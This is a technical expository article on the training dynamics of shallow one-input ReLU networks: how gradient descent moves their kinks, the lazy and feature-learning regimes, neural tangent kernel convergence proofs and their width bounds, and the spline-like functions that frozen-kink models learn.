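# Whether gradient descent moves the kinks of a shallow ReLU network, and the debate over lazy training and feature learning

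## Kinks in a shallow ReLU network and what makes them move

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the function fits a set of examples. A shallow network has a single layer of hidden units between its input and output. When those units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the function consists of straight pieces, and each hidden unit adds a kink where two pieces meet at an angle. The kinks start at random places. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. It could leave the kinks about where they were and adjust only how sharply the function bends at each one, or it could move the kinks along the input axis to places that suit the data.

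The difference matters because a network with fixed kinks is a linear model, a weighted sum of building blocks chosen at random before training. Statisticians have long understood such models. If the kinks move, the building blocks come to depend on the data. Researchers call training lazy when the building blocks hardly change and speak of feature learning when they do. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) report that feature learning is widely believed to lie behind the performance of modern networks. The debate covers networks of all sizes and shapes, but it is easiest to study when the input is a single number. Each kink is then a point on a line with a position and a speed, and a few lines of calculus show what makes it move.

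### The network

The ReLU is the function (z)₊ = max(0, z). It returns zero for a negative number and returns a positive number unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of m such units and one input x computes

f(x) = v₁(w₁x + b₁)₊ + v₂(w₂x + b₂)₊ + … + vₘ(wₘx + bₘ)₊

Each unit has an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight v. The number of units, m, is the width of the network. We leave out the overall constant that many papers add to f, since it has no kink.

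A unit is on where wx + b is positive and off elsewhere. It switches at its kink, β = −b/w, also called a "breakpoint" or "knot". The unit is on to the right of the kink if w is positive and to the left if w is negative. With several inputs, the kink becomes a line, a plane or, in general, a hyperplane, which is harder to draw and much harder to follow through training.

Where a unit is on, it adds a straight line of slope wv to the function. The product μ = wv is the unit's slope change, the amount by which it bends the function at its kink. (If the unit is on to the left of its kink, the slope changes by −wv from left to right.) For example, a network with two units, one with w = 1, b = 0, v = 1 and the other with w = 1, b = −1, v = −2, has kinks at 0 and 1 with slope changes 1 and −2. The function is flat up to 0, climbs with slope 1 until x = 1, and falls with slope −1 after that.

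The activation pattern at an input is the list of units that are on at that input. During training, the pattern at a training point can change only when a kink crosses that point. As long as no kink crosses any training point, each unit stays on at the same training points and the network behaves fairly simply, so much of the theory reduces to counting crossings.

Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines*, describe the network by its kinks and slope changes instead of its weights. The function depends on each unit only through its kink β, its slope change μ and the side on which the unit is active. Each unit has three parameters, w, b and v, which leaves one number per unit that has no effect on the function but a large effect on how the function changes during training.

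### Training and the starting positions

At a training point x with target y, the residual r is the prediction minus the target, f(x) − y, so it is negative when the network predicts too low. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared residuals over all training points. Gradient descent computes how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size is also called the learning rate. As the step size shrinks to zero, the parameters follow a smooth path called the gradient flow, and we can describe their motion with velocities. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow.

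The loss depends only on the function's values at the training points. An over-parametrised network, which has many more units than training points, can fit the data in many different ways. Sahs and colleagues prove that whenever the kinks separate the training points, so that no straight piece contains more than one of them, infinitely many parameter settings bring the loss to exactly zero. We can therefore infer little about where the kinks are from a perfect fit, and two networks that both fit perfectly can give very different outputs between the training points. The kinks' final positions depend on where they started and how they moved.

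As for where they start, the usual practice is to draw the weights at random. If the input weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w, and the biases from another with standard deviation σ_b, then each kink is minus the ratio of two independent Gaussians. Sahs and colleagues write out the result, a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with scale σ_b/σ_w. Its density at β is

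σ_b σ_w / (π(σ_w²β² + σ_b²))

Half of the kinks lie within one scale unit of the origin, and about 6% lie more than ten units out. If w is instead uniform between −a_w and a_w and b is uniform between −a_b and a_b, the density of kinks is flat out to a distance a_b/a_w and then falls off as 1/β². Half of the kinks again lie within the flat region. In both cases the kinks concentrate around zero, whether or not zero is a special place in the data. In the Gaussian case, distant kinks also tend to have smaller slope changes, because they usually come from units with small w.

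In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues proposed a now-common initialization that gives the input weights of such a network a variance of 2 and the output weights a variance of 2/m, where m is the width. The change in slope at each kink then has variance 4/m. At a width of 10,000, a typical unit changes the slope by about 0.02, upward as often as downward, so no single unit has much effect on the function.

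Practice varies on the biases. The same recipe usually sets them to exactly zero, and since β = −b/w, every kink then starts at 0. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, point out that zero biases are the default in the widely used software libraries TensorFlow and Keras. However many units it has, a network that starts this way is a straight line on each side of 0, so some kinks have to move if it is to fit a target that curves anywhere else.

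### The velocity of a kink

Take one unit and drop its index. All sums below run over the training points where the unit is on, because at the other points it contributes nothing and a small change to its weights contributes nothing either. For the squared loss, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = −v Σ r x

db/dt = −v Σ r

dv/dt = −Σ r(wx + b)

The kink is β = −b/w, and differentiating that ratio gives dβ/dt = −(db/dt + β dw/dt)/w. Putting in the first two lines yields the velocity of the kink:

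**dβ/dt = (v/w) Σ r(1 + βx)**

The factor v/w depends only on the unit's own weights. The kink moves fast when the output weight v is large and the input weight w is small, and slowly when the sizes are reversed. The sum depends on the data and the current errors. If two units have kinks at the same place and are active at the same data points, they have the same sum, and their kinks differ in speed only through v/w.

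To see why the kink moves in this direction, suppose it is near 0, its unit is on to the right, and the predictions on that side are too low, so the residuals are negative. If the unit bends the function upward, the velocity is negative and the kink moves left, which raises the function wherever the unit is on. If the unit bends the function downward, v/w is negative and the kink moves right, which also raises the function.

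The term βx arises because gradient flow changes w as well as the bias. If only the bias changed, the sum would be just Σ r. Changing w tilts the unit's line, which shifts the point where it crosses zero unless that point is x = 0. The position of the origin therefore matters. For a training point right next to the kink, the factor is about 1 + β², so with the same v/w, a kink at 3 responds ten times as strongly to the error at a neighbouring point as a kink at 0 does.

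If a unit is off at every training point, the sum is empty and all three of its parameters have zero velocity, so its kink never moves again. When a kink crosses a training point x, the sum gains or loses that point's term and the velocity jumps by (v/w) r(1 + x²). The jump can be large enough to reverse the kink's direction, and then the kink either gets stuck at the training point or is pushed away from it, which is how some networks form clusters of kinks. The loss has no ordinary gradient exactly at the crossing, so Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, use a generalised gradient that agrees with the ordinary one everywhere else.

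The slope change needs only the product rule. Since μ = wv, its velocity is v dw/dt + w dv/dt, and after replacing b with −wβ this becomes

**dμ/dt = −(w² + v²) Σ r x + w²β Σ r**

Sahs and colleagues print both equations in this form but define the residual the other way round, as target minus prediction. With that definition, the equations would move the kinks in the direction that increases the loss. The derivation in an earlier version, *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), uses gradients that are correct for prediction minus target, so the equations are right and the definition has the wrong sign.

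When the biases are initialized to zero, every β starts at 0, so each kink's initial velocity simplifies to (v/w) Σ r. All units that face right have the same Σ r. The kinks spread out only because v/w differs between units, and they leave the origin in both directions because v/w is positive for some units and negative for others.

### One function at several speeds

Each unit's spare number affects how fast its kink moves and its slope changes. Multiplying a unit's w and b by some positive α and dividing its v by α leaves the function unchanged, because (αwx + αb)₊ equals α(wx + b)₊. The kink and the slope change stay the same, but v/w becomes v/(α²w), so the kink moves α² times more slowly. In the equation for the slope change, w² grows by a factor of α² and v² shrinks by the same factor, so if the unit's input weight was already the larger of the two, its slope now changes about α² times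 faster.

For example, suppose a unit has w = 1, b = 0 and v = 0.01, which is roughly what He's recipe produces at a width of 20,000. Its kink is at 0 and its slope change is 0.01. Suppose also that the unit is on at two training points, x = 1 and x = 2, and that the network's prediction is 1 too low at both. Then Σ r = −2 and Σ r x = −3. The kink moves at a rate of 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, while the slope change grows at a rate of (1 + 0.0001) × 3, or about 3. The unit therefore reduces the error almost entirely by increasing its slope change, and its kink barely moves.

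Now write the same unit with w = v = 0.1. The product is still 0.01 and the kink is still at 0, so nobody who saw only the function could tell the difference. The kink's velocity is now 1 × (−2) = −2, a hundred times faster, and the slope change grows at only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. One can carry on in the same direction to w = 0.01 and v = 1:

| w | v | velocity of the kink | velocity of the slope change | v² − w² − b² |
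|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 3.0003 | −0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −200 | 3.0003 | 0.9999 |

Sahs and colleagues describe the limit of small α as one where kinks move a lot and slopes change very little. In their equation, the slope change slows only until w and v are about equal. As α shrinks further, it speeds up again, as the last row shows. This is due to the growing input weight, whereas the fast slope change in the top row was due to the output weight. The kink still gets faster from row to row, so their main point holds, but slowly changing slopes don't reliably indicate that a network is learning features.

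The −200 also needs careful interpretation, because a unit with a tiny w has a kink that is very sensitive to its bias. Such a kink can move across the whole data range while changing the function by a hundredth, so the distance it has moved means little without the size of its slope change. Williams and colleagues therefore plot each unit as a point in a plane, where the direction from the centre gives the kink's position and the distance gives the unit's overall size, |v|√(w² + b²).

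The numbers in the table describe only the first instant. A unit could in principle start in the top row and drift to the bottom one during training. What prevents this, as Williams and colleagues show, is that gradient flow keeps the quantity

v² − w² − b²

constant for each unit. To check it, multiply each of the three velocities by twice its own parameter and combine them with these signs. The change in v² is −2v Σ r(wx + b), and the changes in w² and b² add up to −2wv Σ r x − 2bv Σ r, which is the same thing. The difference is therefore zero at all times, whatever the data and the residuals are. With finite steps it drifts by an amount proportional to the square of the step size, which small steps keep small.

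Because this quantity is conserved, each unit keeps its initial balance between input and output weights. If the quantity is strongly negative, w² + b² can never fall below its absolute value, and while v is still small the unit mostly grows or shrinks with its kink fixed. If the quantity is strongly positive, v can never reach zero, so the output weight keeps its sign, and the kink moves easily because w and b are small relative to v. Williams and colleagues call these extremes the kernel regime and the adaptive regime, respectively. Kunin and colleagues derive a similar law for a simpler model in which the layers have different learning rates. The conserved quantity there depends on those rates, so raising one layer's rate also shifts the balance. Under He initialization with zero biases, v² is typically about 2/m and w² about 2, so the quantity is negative for most units of a wide network,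 though Holzmüller and Steinwart note that it is positive for some.

So far the change of scale has been relative, one layer against the other. Initialisation scale can also mean the overall size of the starting weights. Changing this size is not a symmetry, because multiplying every w, b and v by a factor s multiplies the function by s². In the equations of motion, the ratio v/w stays the same, so for given residuals the kinks move at the same speed as before, but the slopes change s² times faster. With large weights the network therefore removes its errors quickly, and the kinks stop moving once the residuals are gone. The distance a kink covers depends on how long the errors last as much as on its ratio v/w. Greater width also shortens this time, because more units reduce the same error together.

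### Linearisation and the two regimes

Most of the literature states the question without mentioning kinks. It asks whether the network stays close to its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around the starting parameters. Write θ for all the parameters together and θ₀ for their starting values. The linearised network is

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. It is linear in the parameters, though it can still be a complicated function of x.

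For a single ReLU unit the approximation is easy to write out. Let Δw, Δb and Δv be the changes since the start. At an input where the unit was on to begin with, the linearised output changes by

Δv(w₀x + b₀) + v₀(Δw x + Δb)

and where the unit was off it does not change at all. The first term is a new slope change at the old kink. The second term stands in for the movement of the kink, and it does so in a peculiar way. At the old kink β₀ it equals −μ₀Δβ to first order, where Δβ is the distance that the real kink has moved. So the linearised function does not have a kink in a new place. It has a small jump at the old place, of just the height that makes the values further along come out right. On the stretch between the old and the new position the approximation is wrong.

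Linearisation therefore fails for a unit exactly at the training points that its kink has crossed. At points where the unit was on throughout, the only error is the product Δv(Δw x + Δb), which is negligible as long as the parameter changes are small. So lazy training in a shallow ReLU network is almost the same as the kinks not moving, except that a kink can move between two adjacent training points without making the approximation inaccurate at the data.

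The other standard tool is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It is a function of two inputs, and it says how much a gradient step on the error at one input changes the prediction at the other. To compute it, one multiplies the derivative of f(x) with respect to a parameter by the derivative of f(x′) with respect to the same parameter and adds up over all parameters. For the shallow network here, that gives

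Θ(x, x′) = Σ (wx + b)₊(wx′ + b)₊ + (1 + xx′) Σ v²

where the first sum runs over all units and the second over the units that are on at both inputs. Under gradient flow the prediction at any x changes at the rate −Σ Θ(x, xₙ) rₙ, summed over the training points xₙ and their residuals rₙ.

The first part of the kernel comes from the output weights, which change the slopes but leave the kinks in place. The second part comes from the input weights and biases, which move the kinks. For the inputs x = 1 and x = 2, the unit in the table contributes 2 to the first part and 0.0003 to the second when w = 1 and v = 0.01. When w = 0.01 and v = 1, it contributes 0.0002 to the first part and 3 to the second.

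In general the kernel changes as the parameters do, which makes the equation for the predictions hard to solve. If the kernel stays constant, the solution is simple. The vector of residuals at time t is the starting vector multiplied by the matrix exponential e^(−tΘ), so each component of the error decays exponentially at its own rate, and training amounts to kernel regression, a classical method. Jacot and colleagues proved that under their scaling of the weights the kernel is random at the start, but tends to a fixed limit as the width goes to infinity and stays there during training. Their theorem about training assumes an activation function with two derivatives, which the ReLU lacks, though they remark that the assumption does not seem strictly necessary.

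In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the network stays close to its linearisation throughout training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), who named the regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, emphasise that this closeness lasts until the end of training. Every network follows its linearisation for the first few steps, because its parameters have not moved far yet. This behaviour needs explaining only if it continues after the loss has dropped substantially.

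The input weights still change in lazy training. Jacot and colleagues observe that each hidden unit changes less as the layer gets wider, but the units' combined changes still affect the output. Many tiny shifts in the kinks can therefore add up. A stricter model, the random-feature model, freezes the hidden units and trains only the output weights, so its kernel consists of the first sum alone. Both models have fixed kinks, but their kernels differ, so they can fill the gaps between training points differently.

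In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, active or adaptive, training substantially changes the hidden units, and with them the kinks and the kernel. Kunin and colleagues treat lazy and rich as two ends of a spectrum. To place a network on it, they compare the table of kernel values at the training points before and after training. Their measure ranges from 0, when the two tables are proportional, to 1. It sensibly ignores the kernel's overall size, because doubling the kernel speeds up learning without changing how similar inputs are relative to one another.

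### Three positions

One position is that kinks barely move in a wide network with a standard initialization, because each unit needs to change very little. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) prove that when only the biases are trained, the share of units that switch on or off at a training point over any fixed training time shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the network's width.

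Another view is that kinks move and gather at a few places that the data determine. Maennel and colleagues observed this in 2018 for networks with small starting weights. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) supports it with an analysis of noisy training with weight decay under mean-field scaling. This scaling divides the output by the width m and raises the learning rates to match, so single units keep moving however wide the network is.

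Chizat and colleagues argue that a choice of scale, often unintentional, determines whether a network trains lazily. In their view, width alone does not determine this, and the same network can train lazily or not depending on the scale.

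## The case that kinks stay put in wide networks

If a wide network's predictions are too low by 1 and a million units share the correction, each unit needs to contribute only about a millionth. A tiny shift of its kink is enough, and the kinks stop moving once the errors are gone. Several groups proved theorems based on this idea in 2018. One of the clearest is in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018), and its proof is short enough to follow from start to finish.

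### The argument

Du and colleagues divide the output by √m and set each output weight v to 1 or −1 at random. In their main theorem they then leave v alone and train only the hidden layer. We can treat the bias as one more weight by writing **w** for the pair (w, b) and **x** for the pair (x, 1), so that a unit is on where the product **w**·**x** is positive. All entries of **w** start as standard Gaussians. We also take every **x** to have length 1, because other lengths only change the constants. The network is then

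f(x) = (1/√m) Σ v (**w**·**x**)₊

The factor 1/√m carries over to the derivatives. Under gradient flow, each **w** therefore moves at a speed of at most

(1/√m) Σ |r| ≤ √(n/m) ‖r‖

where n is the number of training points and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. For the same errors, a network with a hundred times as many units moves each one at a tenth of the speed. (The √m matters here. Mean-field scaling leads to strongly nonlinear training even at infinite width, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*.)

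A slow unit can still go far if it has enough time, so we need to know how long the errors last. The residuals follow the equation dr/dt = −Hr, where H is the table of kernel values at the training points. Because the output weights are fixed, H contains only the part of the kernel that comes from moving kinks. Its entry for two training points is

H(x, x′) = (**x**·**x′**) × (share of units that are on at both points)

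The smallest eigenvalue of H is the decay rate of the slowest component of the error. Let λ₀ be its value at initialization in the limit of infinite width. While the smallest eigenvalue of the actual H stays above λ₀/2, the sum of squared residuals falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). Adding up the speed over all future time then gives a finite distance, and no **w** ever moves further than

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀√m)

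Du and colleagues omit the 2, a slip that affects only the constant. If the targets and the starting predictions are about 1 in size, ‖r(0)‖ is about √n, and each unit moves by at most on the order of n/(λ₀√m).

A unit whose weights **w** move by at most R changes its **w**·**x** at a training point **x** by at most R, so it can switch there only if **w**·**x** started between −R and R. The units that can switch are mostly those whose kinks start very near **x**. At initialization **w**·**x** is a standard Gaussian, so it lands in that interval with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Since R shrinks like 1/√m, so does the share of units that can switch.

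The kernel H depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, so only these switches can change it. Each of its n² entries involves two data points, and a unit can switch at either one, so an entry changes by at most 1.6R on average. The total change stays below λ₀/4 if R is smaller than a constant times λ₀/n². In a moderately wide network, the smallest eigenvalue of H starts at or above ¾λ₀, so it stays at or above λ₀/2, as we assumed when estimating how far the units move.

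This looks circular, since the kernel is stable because the units barely move, and the units barely move because the kernel is stable. To get out of the circle, consider the first moment at which any unit has moved by R. Until then the kernel was stable, so the errors decayed, and the unit can have moved by at most about n/(λ₀√m). If that is less than R, the moment never comes. Requiring n/(λ₀√m) to be below λ₀/n² gives the width in the theorem,

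m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴

with a further factor that grows as one demands a smaller chance of an unlucky initialization. The error then falls to zero exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the width. Du and colleagues prove the same for gradient descent with small finite steps and, at a slightly larger width, for gradient flow on both layers.

### The 2018 proofs and the width they need

The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues dates from June 2018, but it covers only a bounded training time. The ReLU proofs rely on an observation about activation patterns that Li and Liang (2018) made that August in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. They compared the true gradient with the gradient computed as if every unit kept its starting pattern. For most units the two are exactly equal for a limited number of steps, and that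 number grows with the width. Their guarantee requires more units for smaller errors, so it does not show that any finite width takes the loss to zero. Du and colleagues removed this dependence in October, and a month later Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended the approach to deep networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*.

Two of these papers also counted switches. Li and Liang trained on synthetic data with ten classes and found that less than a tenth of the activation patterns changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the tendency was the same but less clear. Du and colleagues used 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random targets, and found that the share of switches fell as they widened the network. Random points in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, which makes λ₀ large, so this experiment is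 close to the best case for the argument.

The logic of the proof is now about as secure as it can be. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a version for two-layer networks that the proof assistant Lean has checked. However, that version uses the smooth activation function tanh, so it has no kinks and no equivalent of the step about switching.

For 1,000 training points, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and dividing by λ₀⁴ makes the required width even larger. In *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) credit Song and Yang with lowering the requirement to n⁴/λ₀⁴ in 2019, and lower it themselves to n²/λ₀². They create the units in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, so the network's initial output is exactly zero. For classification with the logistic loss, they need only about (log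 n)/γ² units, where γ measures how clearly the kernel separates the two classes. The theorem guarantees that this loss falls below any chosen positive level, though it never reaches zero.

If the data are random, even fewer units are enough. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, shows that n random points in d dimensions require a width only somewhat above both n and (n/d)⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 10,000 units for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, which is quite an ordinary size for a network.

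### Training points that lie close together

All of this depends on λ₀. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two input vectors are parallel. With the bias included, this only requires the training points to be distinct. The biases must also start at random values, because if they all start at zero, λ₀ is zero whenever three training points lie on the same side of 0. Even when λ₀ is positive, it can be extremely small.

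Take two training points whose vectors **x** and **x′** are at a small angle θ. A unit treats them differently only if its kink falls between them, and a share θ/π of the kinks do. Suppose the prediction is too high at one point and too low at the other by the same amount. The diagonal entries of H are ½ and the entry for the pair is cos θ (½ − θ/2π), so this error decays at a rate of

½ − cos θ (½ − θ/2π) ≈ θ/2π

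The smallest eigenvalue for the whole training set cannot exceed that for any two of its points, so λ₀ is also at most about θ/2π. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) contains a finite-width version with a constant 1.5 times as large. For points on a sphere of fixed dimension that are at least δ apart, *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of order δ², up to logarithmic factors.

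In one dimension, some training points must be close together once there are many of them. With 30 points between −1 and 1, the vectors (x, 1) all lie within a quarter circle, so at least two neighbours are separated by an angle of 0.054 radians or less, and λ₀ is at most 0.0093. The bound n⁶/λ₀⁴ is then at least about 10¹⁷ units, and n²/λ₀² is at least about ten million, again ignoring constants. A network with a few dozen units could fit the same 30 points if someone placed the kinks by hand.

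Part of this is slack in the proofs, but the small eigenvalue also reflects a real effect. If two close neighbours have different targets, the error there lasts long after the network has fitted everything else, and keeps pushing on nearby kinks. Razborov distinguishes two ways training might leave the lazy regime, through a large number of switches overall or through a concentration of switches at a few inputs. Close neighbours with different targets seem likely to cause such a concentration, which an average over all training points could easily hide.

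### Training only the biases

Chaudhari and Moura test the claim directly by training only the biases. With w and v fixed, every slope change keeps its starting value, so the network can reduce its errors only by moving its kinks. A quick estimate shows that the kinks don't have to move far. A typical slope change is of order 1/√m. If the kink also shifts by about 1/√m, the function beyond it rises or falls by about 1/m. If the changes from all m units are in the right direction, they add up to a change in the prediction that does not shrink with the width.

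The kernel is unusually simple in this case. For two inputs it equals

(c/m) × (number of units that are on at both)

where c is a constant set by the scale of the weights and biases. This is exact at every width and at every moment of training. The kernel changes only when a unit switches at one of the two inputs, and each switch changes it by at most c/m.

As long as no unit switches on or off at a training point, each prediction is a fixed term plus a weighted sum of the zeros and ones in that point's activation pattern. Training is then ordinary least squares with the patterns as features, and it can fit every set of targets exactly if and only if the patterns at the n training points are linearly independent. Otherwise, some targets leave an error that only a switch can remove. When a bias crosses the value at which its unit switches at a training point, a new least-squares problem begins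 from there, so training as a whole is a sequence of these problems.

Chaudhari and Moura bound the number of switches using the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss. The residuals therefore never exceed their starting size, so each bias moves at a speed of at most a constant over √m, and in training time T it moves at most T times that speed. With high probability, at most K√m of the m units start close enough to a given training point to switch there, where K does not depend on the width. The share of units that switch is then at most K/√m, which goes to zero as the width grows, although their number may increase.

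In their experiment, they drew 30 training inputs and 500 test inputs at random from the unit sphere in five dimensions. The target was sin(2x₁) + ½x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the first two coordinates. They ran 3,000 steps of gradient descent at each of four widths and compared the activation patterns before and after.

| Width | Units switched per training point | Share of units | Relative change in the kernel | Difference from least squares with frozen patterns |
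|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The last column shows how far the network's test predictions differ from those of a model that keeps every pattern at its starting state, relative to how much training changed that model's predictions. Each time the width quadruples, the number of switches roughly doubles and the share roughly halves. The fitted exponents are 0.48 and −0.52, close to the ½ and −½ in the theorem. The kernel changes even less than the theorem allows, with an exponent of −0.75. Chaudhari and Moura explain that this is because switches in opposite directions partly cancel, and a switch at one input doesn't affect a kernel entry if the unit is off at the other input.

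This is good evidence for the square-root law, though it comes from one smooth target and 30 randomly placed points. The four networks had also reached very different training losses after 3,000 steps, from about 0.006 for the narrowest to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the widest. With more steps, the narrowest network might have switched more of its units, which would make the share of switched units fall more steeply with width.

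A more important restriction of the theorem is that the training time T is fixed. Unlike the 2018 argument, the proof needs no assumption about λ₀, but K grows in proportion to T. The slowest component of the error takes about 1/λ₀ to decay, so T must be at least that long for the bound to hold until the network has fitted the data. A small λ₀ therefore makes K large. Du and colleagues cover infinite training time by using the exponential decay of the error, but the width they require grows with powers of 1/λ₀.

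A stronger result, which *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) takes from earlier work, covers training that runs to the end. The kernel of a wide ReLU network stays close to its infinite-width limit throughout training, both at the training points and at all inputs in a bounded region, provided the width is polynomial in n and 1/λ₀. So the restriction to a fixed time can be lifted, but every known way of doing so involves the smallest eigenvalue.

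### Small movements and crossed points

These theorems allow kinks to cross training points in a wide network, and measurements show that many do. In the widest network of Chaudhari and Moura, 231 units switched per training point, or about 6,900 switches over all 30 points, compared with 960 in the narrowest. The average unit switched less often in the widest network, ending up on the other side of 0.42 training points, compared with 3.75 in the narrowest. Because the total rises with width, it would be a mistake to expect crossings to stop in a wide enough network.

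The proofs require only that the share of units that switch is small. The kernel is an average over all units, so a few hundred switches among 16,384 hardly affect it. Linearisation still fails for the units that have switched, but their kinks have only just crossed the training point, so the error there is about as small as their movement.

With one-dimensional inputs, m kinks spread over the range of the data are about 1/m of the range apart, and each moves by about 1/√m of the range. At a width of 10,000, a kink moves by roughly a hundredth of the range and passes the starting places of about a hundred others, so the order of the kinks changes substantially. But they hardly move compared with the gaps between training points, which do not depend on the width. Whether kinks "stay put" depends on which gaps their movement is compared with, and only the gaps between training points matter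 for the predictions at those points.

A few kinks do move far, because the bound limits only the movement of w and b. If both start at around 1/√m, a change of that size can move the kink anywhere. This happens with probability of order 1/m, so a network of any width should have a handful of these units. The function's slope changes by an amount of order 1/m at each of their kinks, much less than at a typical kink, so these units have little influence on the function.

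When each of m units moves by only about 1/√m, the sum of the squared movements still does not shrink with the width. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, observe this in the last hidden layer of wide ReLU networks, where the changes in individual activations vanish but their combined size does not. They conclude that the division into lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. That is a fair point about the layer as a whole, but it does not show that the kinks move appreciably, because the combined size of the starting weights is of order √m, and the movement relative to that still goes to zero.

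The argument proves that a network fits the data if few of its units switch, but leaves open whether networks with many switches also fit. A perfect fit therefore does not prove that few units switched. Razborov trained the hidden layers of networks with 100 to 1,000 units on 100 to 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, ten times for each combination. Every run converged, though some did so only after he lowered the learning rate. His theorem does not cover the runs with 100 units and 1,000 points, because it requires more units than points. He also found that the smallest eigenvalue behaved well far outside the range in which anyone would expect the kernel to stay constant, until the number of training points nearly equaled the number of hidden-layer weights.

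Proofs of this kind also exist, but only for special data. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows that gradient flow can fit the training points without lazy training if the inputs are only weakly correlated. The paper ensures this by requiring the input dimension to be larger than n², where n is the number of training points, so the result doesn't cover data on a line.

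## What a network with frozen kinks learns

A wide network can fit its training data while its kinks barely move, but a perfect fit doesn't determine what the function does between the training points. For frozen kinks, the answer is fairly definite. If the kinks start out evenly spread along the axis and the output weights do most of the learning, the function approaches a natural cubic spline as the width grows, although nothing in a ReLU network is cubic. This spline is a smooth curve long used in numerical analysis to join data points. The answer also depends on exactly what is frozen, and three different models are easy to confuse here.

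### Three models with the same starting kinks

The random-feature model trains only the output weights, so its kinks stay fixed, while the real network's kinks can move. Both models produce continuous functions. The full linearisation also keeps the initial kinks, but its output can jump at them because it adds two functions for each unit, which equal v₀ and v₀x where the unit is active at initialisation and zero elsewhere.

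A single unit is enough to tell them apart. Let it start with w = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, and let the training points be −1 and 1 with targets 0 and 0.8. The real network can fit them by lowering b to −0.2, which moves the kink to 0.2. The linearised network can make the same change to b, but its function then drops by 0.2 at the old kink. The random-feature model has to lower v to 0.8. (Gradient descent would mix these changes. The pure cases are easier to read.)

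| x | Random features | Linearisation | Real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All three fit perfectly and they disagree in between.

As long as no kink crosses a training point, there is also an exact description of the real network at the data. Write p = vw and q = vb for each unit. The prediction at a training point xₙ is then

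f(xₙ) = Σ (p xₙ + q)

summed over the units that are on at xₙ. Since that list of units does not change, the predictions are linear in the numbers p and q, however far the weights themselves have moved. This is a gated linear model: each unit is a straight line behind a gate, and at the training points the gates stay as they were. Between the training points a unit's gate opens at −q/p, which moves as p and q change, so there the model is no longer linear.

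Between two neighbouring training points, a unit whose kink lies outside the gap adds only a straight line. The function can therefore depart from the line joining the two points only through kinks inside the gap, and this is where the three models can differ.

In a wide network, the difference between the random-feature model and the full linearisation depends on the relative size of the layers' initial weights. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, start with input weights of ordinary size and output weights of order 1/√m, where m is the width, and use the same learning rate for all weights. Training then changes the network's function almost entirely through the output weights. The two models' predictions differ by at most order 1/m, and the real network stays within order 1/√m of both. In their experiments, the difference between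 training all layers of a real network and training only the last shrank even faster, roughly as m^(−3/2). With these initial weights, we can therefore study the random-feature model to learn about the full linearisation and the real network.

### From small weights to a smooth curve

Suppose that all output weights start at zero and only they are trained. The outputs of all hidden units at a training point form a vector, so n training points give n vectors. Gradient flow can change the output weights only by adding combinations of these vectors. Any other output weights that fit the data differ from the ones gradient flow finds by a vector at right angles to all n, so by Pythagoras they are longer. Gradient flow therefore reaches the output weights with the smallest Σ v² among all those that fit the data.

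What does a small Σ v² mean for the function? Going from left to right through a kink, the slope changes by |w|v, whichever way the unit faces. Let p(x) now be the density of starting kinks. A short stretch of length h around x contains about m p(x) h kinks, and their slope changes have to add up to f″(x)h. The cheapest way to do this is to make each v proportional to |w|, and the cost is f″(x)²h divided by m p(x) times the average w² of the units there. Adding up all the stretches, we find that the network minimises

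**∫ f″(x)² / ν(x) dx**

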